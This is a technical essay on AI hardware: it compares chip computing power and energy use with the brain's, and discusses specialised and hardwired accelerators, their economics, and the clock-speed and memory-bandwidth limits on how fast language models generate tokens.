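According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, one H100 does 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, almost exactly Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the brain. (NVIDIA lists twice as much, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero.) The chip draws up to 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20. Including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the total is 1,370 watts, nearly 70 times the brain's.

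In August 2026 American industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), a publication of the US Energy Information Administration. An hour's electricity then costs:

- 6.7 cents for the H100 alone (0.7 × 9.64)
- 13.2 cents for the H100 with its share of the server and cooling (1.37 × 9.64)
- 0.19 cents for a brain, if it could run on electricity (0.02 × 9.64)

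The brain runs on food, which costs much more than electricity for the same amount of energy. Twenty watts comes to about 410 kilocalories a day, a fifth of a 2,000-kilocalorie diet. If that diet costs $10 a day, the brain's share is about $2, or nearly 9 cents an hour. The brain also needs food outside working hours. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports a review of brain-imaging research which found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one. If the full day's cost is spread over eight working hours, the brain's food costs about 26 cents per hour worked, more than the H100's electricity.

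None of these amounts matters much next to an accountant charging $60 an hour. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of a chip, since SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of an H100 at between $1.17 and $1.78 an hour. But the sums rest on Carlsmith's central estimate, and the electricity bill rises in step with the FLOP/s required:

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | H100s | Electricity per hour, with servers and cooling |
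|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 0.13 cents |
| 10^15 | 1 | 13 cents |
| 10^17 | 100 | $13 |
| 10^21 | 1,000,000 | $132,000 |

If matching the brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s, the H100 would do the brain's work on less power than the brain uses. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the electricity alone would cost about as much as a low-paid worker's wages, and at 10^21 no employer could afford the electricity.

The gap in energy use also matters when there are many chips. A hundred million H100s running all year, with their servers and cooling, would use about 1,200 billion kilowatt-hours, while a hundred million brains use about 18 billion. The chips' total is 28% of the 4,248 billion that the EIA expects the United States to use in 2026 (DiSavino, 2026, *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*). High energy use is a problem on a small scale too, for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

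*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* goes further and argues that machines far more intelligent than people would need more energy than civilisation can supply. It gives the example of Frontier, a supercomputer that uses 21 million watts to do 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But even at Frontier's efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s would take only about 12,000 watts. The argument works only if matching a brain takes far more computing power than Carlsmith thinks, or if superintelligence takes far more than matching a brain.

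### Whether equal computing power means equal ability

Carlsmith argues that hardware with as much computing power as a brain, which an H100 may have, could not do a brain's work unless someone also supplied the software. For example, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even on Carlsmith's highest estimate, deciding when those neurons fire would take about 300 million FLOP/s, less than a millionth of what an H100 can do. Yet when he wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers also need to know what each connection does, and the map shows only which neurons connect.

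Better instruments may not be enough to discover how the brain processes information. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the techniques did not reveal how it worked.

AI developers have largely avoided this problem by using training to find the software instead of copying the brain. But training takes a lot of computing, and machines usually need many more examples than people do. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself while learning Go. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Carlsmith also cites an image classifier that used about a billion times as much computing in training as it needs to classify one picture. A chip that can run a program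 as capable as a brain may therefore be far too weak to train it.

A model's slow learning matters less for work that many firms need done in much the same way, because a developer can train the model once and then copy it, whereas every accountant has to study for herself. Copying helps less when a client has odd bookkeeping habits that the model must learn from a few old invoices.

Memory is a separate objection, because one H100 stores far less than a brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's storage at about 10^15 bytes, which would fill 12,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A low estimate, with 10^14 synapses storing 4.7 bits each, would still fill more than 700 H100s. But a model may not need to store everything a brain does, since much of what an accountant remembers has nothing to do with accounting. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits on 13 H100s.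 Many users can also share one stored copy, which spreads the cost.

The brain's wiring is harder to imitate efficiently. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives 10^14 FLOP/s, about what a single gaming card can do, as "a very conservative upper bound" for human-level AI. A commenter objected that a brain's spikes are sparse, and that GPUs run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way. A GPU that processes every connection at every step spends most of its computation on silent ones, and one that processes only the active connections has to search throughout its memory for them. The objection applies to a machine that imitates the brain's circuits, but much less to one that does the same tasks using matrix multiplication.

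### Dettmers's much higher estimate

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. His main reason is that a neuron does much more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals, can produce spikes of their own and so process information before it reaches the cell body. Dettmers therefore models each neuron as a small neural network. He gives the tiny granule cells of the cerebellum a grid of 3 × 4 × 5 weights (branches per dendrite × dendrites × time steps) and its largest cells, the Purkinje neurons, a grid of 10 × 1,000 × 5. He considers the total a lower bound because it leaves out learning and the activity of proteins and genes inside the cell.

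Carlsmith notes some support for a number this high. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron, and the network was so large that imitating a whole brain this way could take around 10^21 FLOP/s. But their result doesn't rule out a smaller network that could do the same job. Dettmers also assumes that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, far above Lennie's average for the cortex. And he says that almost all the computation in his estimate takes place in the cerebellum, while the cerebrum carries out almost all the important functions.

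Dettmers thinks it is arrogant to expect machines to manage with less computing power than the brain. He argues that evolution has heavily optimised an organ that uses so much food. But evolution optimised the brain for survival, using materials that can grow inside a skull, and could not start over with a new design. A pocket calculator does long division better than any accountant, using a tiny fraction of the computing power in either estimate for the brain.

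The success of language models is stronger evidence against Dettmers's estimate. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and writes 50 tokens a second for one user does about 10^13 FLOP/s for that user, which is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate and a hundred-millionth of Dettmers's 10^21. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but one a hundred times larger would still use far less than 10^21 FLOP/s. If matching professionals took that much computation, models could not do nearly as well as they do on GDPval.

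Dettmers answered this kind of evidence when computers had begun to beat people at labelling pictures, arguing that labelling is only a small part of seeing. Someone who can't name a plant, for example, may still know how much water it needs. The same objection applies to GDPval, since models do much worse on whole projects like those in the Remote Labor Index. Such projects may need much more computing power, but so far models have improved quickly on them too, without anything close to 10^21 FLOP/s per user.

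### Why the chips came first

Computers reached Carlsmith's central estimate long before models could do much professional work. For most of that time, people lacked software capable of doing the work. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists an Nvidia server from 2017, the DGX-1, at 10^15 FLOP/s. Eight years later, the best model was only just reaching rough parity with experts on GDPval, and agents still failed nearly all the freelance projects. A higher brain estimate doesn't remove the delay, because the Summit supercomputer had already passed 10^17 FLOP/s in 2018.

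Hardware also accounts for part of the delay, because developers need it to make this kind of software. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, at 600 billion operations per token. Running at full speed, a DGX-1 would need about 190 years to do this, while 10,000 H100s would need a week. In 2017 a company could buy enough computing power to run such a model, but training it would have taken thousands of DGX-1 servers and methods that researchers were still inventing. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, whose "biological anchors" forecasts build on Carlsmith's figures, therefore estimated the computing power needed to train a model as well as to run it.

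## Measure what specialised chips gain and what they give up

A general-purpose processor must be able to run any instruction, and the circuitry this requires uses energy at every step. In an accelerator, nearly every step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so its designers can leave out most of the other circuitry. A forecaster needs to know how much more efficient this makes the chip, whether chip makers can repeat the gain, and what happens when the software changes after the chip is finished.

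### Where the gain comes from

Chip designers usually quote energy figures from *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014) by Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University. On the chips he described, an ordinary instruction used about 70 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^−12 joules). Adding two 32-bit whole numbers took 0.1 picojoules, about a seven-hundredth of that. The rest was used to fetch the instruction, decode it, read the numbers from small stores near the arithmetic unit, and coordinate these parts.

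An accelerator spreads this overhead over many operations, because one instruction can start thousands of multiplications. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's first TPU therefore needed little control circuitry, which took up 2% of the chip, much less than in a CPU or GPU.

Lower precision saves energy too. By Horowitz's figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers took 3.7 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers took 0.2. The circuits are also smaller, so more of them fit on the chip. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that an 8-bit multiplier can need a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and that an 8-bit adder can need as little as a 38th of the area. Neural networks, unlike payroll programs, can usually tolerate the rounding, because each result is a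 sum of many products and the small errors partly cancel out.

In Horowitz's figures, fetching data from a computer's main memory used the most energy, at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for 64 bits. Those 64 bits hold eight 8-bit weights, so each weight took at least 160 picojoules to fetch and 0.2 to multiply. A chip that used a weight only once each time it fetched it would use almost all its energy on fetching. If it used the weight for 200 requests at a time, fetching would take only about 1 picojoule per multiplication. Designers therefore put as much memory as they can on the chip itself, and arrange the arithmetic so that the chip uses each number many times before fetching another.

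### Google's first TPU

Google had considered building special chips since 2006, but its data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few programs that would have benefited. But in 2013, the company projected that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google's engineers designed, built and deployed a special chip, the TPU, in 15 months.

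Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was using at the same time. They ran six programs representing 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centres. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than the other two chips, and its performance per watt was 30 to 80 times better. The TPU ran at 700 million cycles a second and the Intel chip at 2.3 billion, so clock speed alone would have been a misleading way to compare them.

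Horowitz's figures might suggest an even bigger gain, of several hundred times. But the Intel chip already spread its overhead to some extent, because one of its instructions could work on up to 32 eight-bit numbers. The TPU also had slow memory. It could do 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, but its memory supplied only 34 billion bytes of weights a second. To keep its multipliers busy, the chip had to use each byte about 1,350 times. One of Google's most heavily used programs used each byte only 200 times:

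200 / 1,350 ≈ 15% of the chip's full speed

Specialised arithmetic units had moved the bottleneck to memory for four of the six programs. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that with the K80's faster memory, the TPU would have been 30 to 50 times faster than the other chips instead of 15 to 30.

These are Google's measurements of its own chip, although it tested programs it really used. The comparison is also out of date, because the K80 had no units designed for neural networks and Nvidia has since added tensor cores and low-precision arithmetic to its GPUs. Today's GPUs therefore already include much of the gain that the TPU showed in 2015, and a forecaster who multiplies an H100's performance by 15 to allow for specialisation would be counting it twice.

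### Deep Blue and the date

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It used 480 custom chips that did little except generate and evaluate chess positions, and together they could search about 200 million positions a second. Few organisations were paying for such chips at the time because, as Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery*, general-purpose processors were improving so quickly that they soon overtook specialised ones. Chess was an exception because companies would pay for the prestige of beating a human champion.

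In late 2006 a program called Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 points to 2, though the score overstates its advantage because Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game. Deep Fritz ran on a computer with two ordinary Intel processors and searched about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth as many as Deep Blue. Better software made up for the slower search, mainly by evaluating positions more accurately and dropping unpromising lines sooner. Programs on ordinary processors had already drawn matches with Kramnik in 2002 and with Kasparov in 2003.

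The custom chips therefore changed the date of the machine's victory by somewhere between five and ten years. Without them, a computer would still have beaten the champion. The same reasoning gives a rough rule for any specialised chip:

years gained = log(advantage of the specialised chip) / log(yearly improvement of ordinary chips)

Peake cites a 2018 lecture by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, who said that the speed of a CPU running one sequence of instructions grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but by only 3% a year by 2018. Ordinary chips would take five and a half years to catch up with a specialised chip's tenfold advantage at the first rate, and 78 years at the second. The second figure overstates the wait, since CPUs also gained processing cores, but the slowdown shows why companies that had no reason to build specialised chips in 1990 had a good reason to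 do so by 2013.

Specialised chips today usually compete with other accelerators, which improve much faster than CPUs. At the recent rate of about 49% a year in performance per dollar, a tenfold advantage puts a chip just under six years ahead. Better software can shorten that lead, as it did in chess. A faster chip also brings automation forward only where hardware is the obstacle. IBM had usable chess software in 1997 and needed speed, but no custom chip could have helped it automate an accountant's job, because nobody had software that could interpret a client's unsorted receipts.

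### Today's chips compared by price

Price-performance is the computing capacity that a dollar buys. Epoch AI has estimated it for the main AI chips, on a scale where the H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 equals 1. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number.

| Chip | Performance per dollar in 2025 (H100 = 1) |
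|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

Google's and Amazon's chips, which are more specialised than Nvidia's, provide more than twice as much per dollar in the table, but specialisation may not account for the whole gap because the prices measure different things. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses the sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and for these chips Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. That leaves out any profit Google or Amazon makes by renting the chips to customers.

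It is easy to work out how much profit would explain the whole gap between the GB300 and the TPU v6e:

1 − 2.33 / 5.88 ≈ 60%

If 60% of a GB300's price is Nvidia's margin, the two chips deliver the same performance per dollar of production cost. Epoch AI says only that Nvidia's margins are relatively high, but Nvidia has reported company-wide gross margins above 70% in recent years. The table is therefore weak evidence that Google's more specialised design is cheaper to make. It is better evidence that a company can save a lot by designing its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's, if it needs enough of them to cover the cost of the design team.

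The right figure depends on who is paying. To estimate what Google spends on running its own models, a forecaster should start from the procurement cost. An accounting firm that rents a TPU pays Google's rental price, so using the 5.88 figure would greatly underestimate the firm's costs.

The figures are also peak speeds from specification sheets. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, comes last in the table with about a third of the H100's score. But Nvidia reduced its arithmetic speed and kept its memory fast. The H20's memory moves about 4 trillion bytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35 trillion, so the H20 compares much better at writing tokens one at a time.

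### A chip with the model built in

Even the best accelerators in the table fetch a model's weights from memory. Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, removed that step by building the weights into the chip. Its first hardwired chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024.

The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes how the chip works, as far as Taalas will disclose. The chip holds the model's weights in read-only memory, whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. According to Ljubisa Bajic, the company's co-founder, a single transistor both stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it. Ordinary rewritable memory holds everything that changes, including the model's record of the conversation so far. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors and draws about 200 watts,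 and a server with ten of them draws 2,500 watts.

Taalas can change the model without designing the chip again. A factory builds a chip in layers, projecting each layer's pattern through a stencil called a mask. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next. Taalas says it can have working hardware two months after receiving a new model.

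Taalas's HC1 chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* gives 1,981 tokens a second for the same model on hardware from Cerebras, which keeps the weights in memory on one enormous chip, and 353 on Nvidia's B200. The HC1 is about 8.6 times as fast as the Cerebras hardware and 48 times as fast as the B200. Taalas measured the speeds of both the HC1 and the B200.

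Those are serial speeds, which overstate the HC1's cost advantage. A B200 that gives one user 353 tokens a second can serve many others at the same time. The HC1 gains little from grouping requests because it has no weights to fetch. Taalas itself claims a cost advantage smaller than 48 times. Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the system costs a twentieth as much to build as its rivals and uses a tenth of the power.

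Taalas also gave up some quality for speed. Llama 3.1 8B was already far behind the best models when Meta released it, and Taalas made it somewhat worse by compressing its weights to 3 and 6 bits. Bajic admits that it performs worse than the same model on a GPU. The company's second-generation design, the HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format and should hold about 20 billion weights per chip. A model with a trillion weights would then need about 50 chips. Because each chip would hold different weights, each would need its own masks for the chip layers that differ.

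Customers can still adjust a hardwired model's behaviour by adding a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, to the rewritable memory. XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* describes another method, in which the fixed memory stores positions in a lookup table instead of the weights themselves, and the operator can load a new table when the chip starts. If the value at position 7 changes from 0.50 to 0.52, every weight that points to position 7 changes with it. According to XPU.pub, this could let one chip run several minor updates of the same model, though not a newly trained one.

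### When a hardwired chip pays for itself

A hardwired chip is worth making if it saves more than it cost to design before a better model replaces the one inside it:

saving per token × tokens served before replacement > design cost + mask cost

Figures for the cost of developing a chip are hard to find. *SPAD*, a 2025 proposal to use one kind of chip to read requests and another to write answers, leaves mask and design costs out of its calculations because companies seldom disclose them and estimates vary widely. Hooker cites $30 million to $80 million, and two to three years, for a new generation of chip. Taalas had spent about $30 million in total when it launched the HC1.

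For the saving, The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the chip at about $0.0075 per million tokens, while Cerebras was charging $0.10 for the same model in February 2026. The saving is then 9.25 cents per million tokens, although this again compares something close to a production cost with a sale price, so the real saving is probably smaller. To recover $30 million, Taalas would have to serve:

$30 million / $0.0925 per million tokens ≈ 324 trillion tokens

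One HC1 running nonstop at 17,000 tokens a second produces about 536 billion tokens a year, so this would take about 600 chips a full year. If customers kept the chips busy only a quarter of the time, it would take about 2,400.

The next model should cost much less, because Taalas can keep most of the design. Suppose the new layers and the engineering cost $2 million. (*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) puts a full set of masks at $2 million to $3 million, but for an older and cheaper manufacturing process.) The chips then need to serve only 22 trillion tokens, which 40 of them could do in a year. But the chips may not stay useful that long. If a better model arrives every six months and the hardware takes two months to make, each chip has four months of useful life, and Taalas would need 120 chips running all the time.

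Falling prices also make the hardwired chip harder to justify. If competition cuts the rival price from 10 cents to 2 cents per million tokens, the saving shrinks to 1.25 cents and the break-even volume rises from 22 trillion tokens to 160 trillion.

Larger models need more masks. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed but did not build a set of 16 hardwired chips for gpt-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. They calculated that the obvious approach, giving every weight its own multiplying circuit, would require more than 200 different sets of masks and cost $6 billion.

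Their solution works because a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. Suppose three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, all have the weight 0.5. A normal chip computes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4, which takes three multiplications. The hardwired chip adds the inputs first and computes 0.5 × 9, which takes one. Each unit in gpt-oss has 2,880 inputs, so the hardwired chip does 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The weights exist only as the pattern of wires that connects each input to the right group. The 16 chips can share all their masks except those for a few layers of wiring. Liu and colleagues estimate the one-off cost at $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later set of weights.

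A $44.3 million update pays for itself after 443 trillion tokens, at an assumed saving of 10 cents per million. That is a lot for a small company, but Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1,300 trillion tokens a month across all its products. Liu and colleagues estimate that over three years their design would deliver 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s if the weights never changed, and 8.57 times as many, about a third less, with a new set each year.

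So the biggest AI companies may easily meet the break-even condition on cost alone. But the condition ignores the difference in value between tokens from older and newer models. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, and Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% a few months later. A company that had hardwired Fable 5 would have had very cheap tokens from a model that failed most of the projects its successor could do.

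According to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*, Google dropped a plan to build the weights of its Gemini model into a chip because it would have gone out of date too quickly. The replacement, Frozen v2, fixes parts of the model's structure but lets Google load new weights. Google reportedly expects it to be 6 to 10 times more efficient than its current TPUs and plans to deploy it from 2028, in smaller numbers than the TPU.

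AMD, which makes GPUs, is betting that there is still a market for hardwired chips. On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine the technology with its own GPUs. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, according to the company's quarterly filing, cited in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to make up most of the AI chip market because they can run newly developed models, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*.

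The most plausible early uses are jobs where an older model is good enough and the volume is huge, such as categorising bank transactions. An accountant who needs a machine to judge whether a client's explanation is believable would still want the newest model. According to XPU.pub, hardwiring makes the most sense in devices whose owners rarely update them, and it probably isn't worth the risk elsewhere until a large customer commits to it.

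### The accelerator wall

The gains from specialising a chip are hard to repeat, as Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), using data sheets from thousands of chips. They estimated how much of each chip's improvement over earlier ones came from more and better transistors, and credited the rest to better design. In Bitcoin mining, for example, performance jumped when miners moved from CPUs to GPUs and then to chips built only for mining. After that, most of the improvement came from better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that when transistors stop improving, specialised chips will soon stop improving too.

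The first TPU shows why. Its control circuitry took up 2% of the chip, so removing all of it would have made room for few extra multipliers. The arithmetic units took up 30%. Filling the whole chip with them would have given it only 3.3 times as many and left no room to store data. Lowering precision has a limit too. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before each weight is a single bit. Taalas's 3-bit weights already made its model worse.

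Google deployed the TPU in 2015, and in 2026 Taalas still achieved another large gain with the HC1. The TPU had reduced the time and energy needed to fetch weights, and the HC1 removed that step. This gain is available only once. After that, a hardwired chip improves like any other, mainly when factories can fit more transistors on it. A forecaster can therefore add a one-off gain of perhaps ten times for work that suits hardwired chips, but should not assume another tenfold gain every few years.

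### The hardware lottery

Specialised chips also influence which software researchers develop. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. The method works back through a network's layers to adjust the weights. This needs matrix multiplication, which CPUs were bad at, and many of the special AI machines of the 1980s suited programs that followed logical rules. Neural networks took off only after researchers borrowed GPUs from video games and film graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

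Specialised chips now give neural networks built from matrix multiplication an advantage over other designs. Capsule networks, for example, are an image-recognition design that keeps better track of how an object's parts fit together, but they use unusual operations that run badly on accelerators. This makes it expensive to find out how good they could become.

This matters for the forecast because nobody knows whether today's kind of model can learn to do whole jobs. If it can, chips built for it bring the date forward. If some work needs a different design, perhaps one that keeps learning from each client's files, the same chips could push the date back by making that design slow and expensive to test. Frozen v2 would increase this delay, since Google would have a reason to keep Gemini's structure for as long as it used the chips. Hooker acknowledges that the size of the effect is hard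 to measure because nobody can rerun history with different hardware. Models built from matrix multiplication have improved enormously since she wrote in 2020, which shows that the idea the hardware favoured was a good one, but we still know little about how well the neglected ideas would have worked.

### Neuromorphic, analogue and optical chips

Some engineers want to replace the digital multiplier. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's spikes, so a circuit uses energy mainly when a signal arrives. Analogue chips represent numbers as voltages and currents. The current through a memory cell equals the voltage times the cell's conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so the memory itself multiplies and adds. Optical chips work similarly, using beams of light.

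Neuromorphic chips save the most energy when few neurons are active, but language models use a large share of their units at every step. Analogue circuits pick up noise, and converting their signals to and from digital form uses energy. Optical chips need the same kind of conversion and still rely on electronic memory.

Few of these chips have reached the market. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, list more than 100 commercial AI products as of summer 2025. Five are analogue, from three American companies, and the survey classes none as neuromorphic or optical. NorthPole, the successor to IBM's neuromorphic chip TrueNorth, does ordinary digital arithmetic on 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit numbers. The designs that Peake says have won real deployment are all digital: GPUs, chips with grids of multipliers like the TPU, and the processors from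 Cerebras and Groq.

Optical chips have made some progress in the laboratory. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor could run standard neural networks, including BERT, almost as accurately as a digital chip. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. The H100, a commercial chip from three years earlier, does 1.4 trillion per watt. An optical chip would have to do much more than close that gap to be worth switching to, because digital chips keep improving and already have the software. Even a conventional chip takes two to three years to develop, so a forecast for the late 2020s can reasonably leave out all of these alternatives.

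## Convert clock speed into working speed

Bostrom compares a chip's 2 billion cycles a second with a neuron's 200 firings a second, a ratio of ten million. If the same ratio held for work, a machine would finish the accountant's 20-hour job in about 7 milliseconds, but most commercial language models take longer than that to write a single token. To find the real ratio, a forecaster has to work out how long the chip spends on each step of producing a token.

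### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Clock speeds rose much faster before 2004 than after. Intel's 486 processor ran at 33 million cycles a second in 1990, and its Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004, more than a hundred times faster. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors had reached only about 6 billion, and the H100 runs at about half the Pentium 4's clock speed.

The rise depended on a pattern that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974, which engineers now call Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to:

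capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the amount of charge per volt that each switch has to move. When engineers shrank a transistor to 0.7 times its width, its capacitance and voltage both fell to 0.7 of their old values, and it could switch 1/0.7 times as often:

0.7 × 0.7² × (1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.5

Each transistor used half the power and took up half the area, so the chip ran about 40% faster without getting hotter.

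In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With a fixed voltage, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × (1 / 0.7) = 1. Each smaller transistor then uses as much power as the old one in half the space, so every square millimetre produces twice the heat. Manufacturers mostly stopped raising the clock speed and used the extra transistors for more parallel arithmetic units. This helps a lot when a chip has many separate calculations, but a model writing one answer has to do its calculations in a long chain.

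### Erdil's 50 tokens a second

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil traces that chain on the A100, the H100's predecessor, which runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. Reading or writing the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With these delays and the overhead of starting each job, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 cycles. A multiplication large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds.

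A typical language model has about 100 layers, and each needs at least two multiplications in a row:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That is 50 tokens a second, with 28 million clock cycles behind each one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds. If each took only the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the chain would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. To get near that speed, an operator would have to spread each multiplication over many chips and leave most of their arithmetic units idle. Erdil's 50 tokens a second is therefore better understood as a speed at which GPUs are cost-effective than as a physical limit.

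A commenter who works on inference accelerators replied that purpose-built hardware could run far faster. The brain has separate physical wiring for every connection, and a chip could have a separate multiplier for every weight. The commenter counted about 564,000 multipliers in an H100, so a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many. If each layer took ten cycles, a 100-layer model at the H100's clock speed would generate almost 1.8 million tokens a second.

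Erdil objected that the speed of light would limit such a machine. A chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometres, and light takes over 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock could not run much above 300,000 cycles a second. The commenter answered that engineers would use something like 10,000 separate chips with optical links between them. But they also expected nobody to build the machine, because slower hardware shared by many users produces more value from the same silicon.

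Ordinary services still run close to Erdil's number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, lists xAI's Grok 4.6 at 58 tokens a second and Google's Gemma 4 31B at 35 in *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B*. Specialised hardware had passed Erdil's number by August 2024, when *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) reported 450 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights. Taalas's HC1, the closest thing to the commenter's design, reaches 17,000 tokens a second with its small model. That is 340 times Erdil's number and about a hundredth of what the commenter's design implies.

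### The memory limit for one request

Memory sets a simpler limit on serial speed. A model has to read its weights once for every token it writes, so for a single request:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion weights. At one byte each, an H100 has to read 31 billion bytes per token, and its memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes a second:

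3,350 billion / 31 billion ≈ 108 tokens per second

No increase in clock speed or FLOP/s would raise this limit unless the memory also got faster.

Developers can raise this limit in several ways. They can store each weight in half a byte, which doubles the limit, or build a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three accepted tokens on average, the H100's limit rises from 108 to 324, before accounting for the time spent drafting. An operator can also divide the weights among several chips, but the gain depends on how the chips share the work.

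### Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack

In December 2025, NVIDIA acquired the technology of Groq, a start-up that built chips for fast inference, in a $20 billion deal. The Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 of these chips. They keep the weights in SRAM, memory that sits on the chip next to the arithmetic units. SRAM is much faster than a GPU's main memory but takes up a lot of space, so each chip has only 500 million bytes of it, with a bandwidth of 150 trillion bytes a second. For the whole rack, NVIDIA (2026) lists 128 billion bytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of about 40,000 trillion bytes a second. That is 12,000 times the bandwidth of an H100 GPU.

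It is tempting to divide the rack's bandwidth by the size of the model:

40,000 trillion / 31 billion ≈ 1.3 million tokens per second

This assumes that all 256 chips can read at once for a single token without waiting for each other. How close the rack can get to this depends on where the operator puts the layers.

One option is to put successive layers on successive chips. The model's 31 billion bytes fill 62 chips. The first chip works through its layers, passes the result to the second and then has nothing more to do for this token. Each chip takes 3.3 microseconds to read its 500 million bytes. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives the delay between chips as 350 nanoseconds, or 0.35 microseconds:

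62 × 3.3 + 61 × 0.35 ≈ 228 microseconds per token, or about 4,400 tokens per second

Only one chip works on a request at any moment, so the request gets one chip's bandwidth, not the whole rack's. Adding chips would allow a larger model or more requests, but would not make any single request faster.

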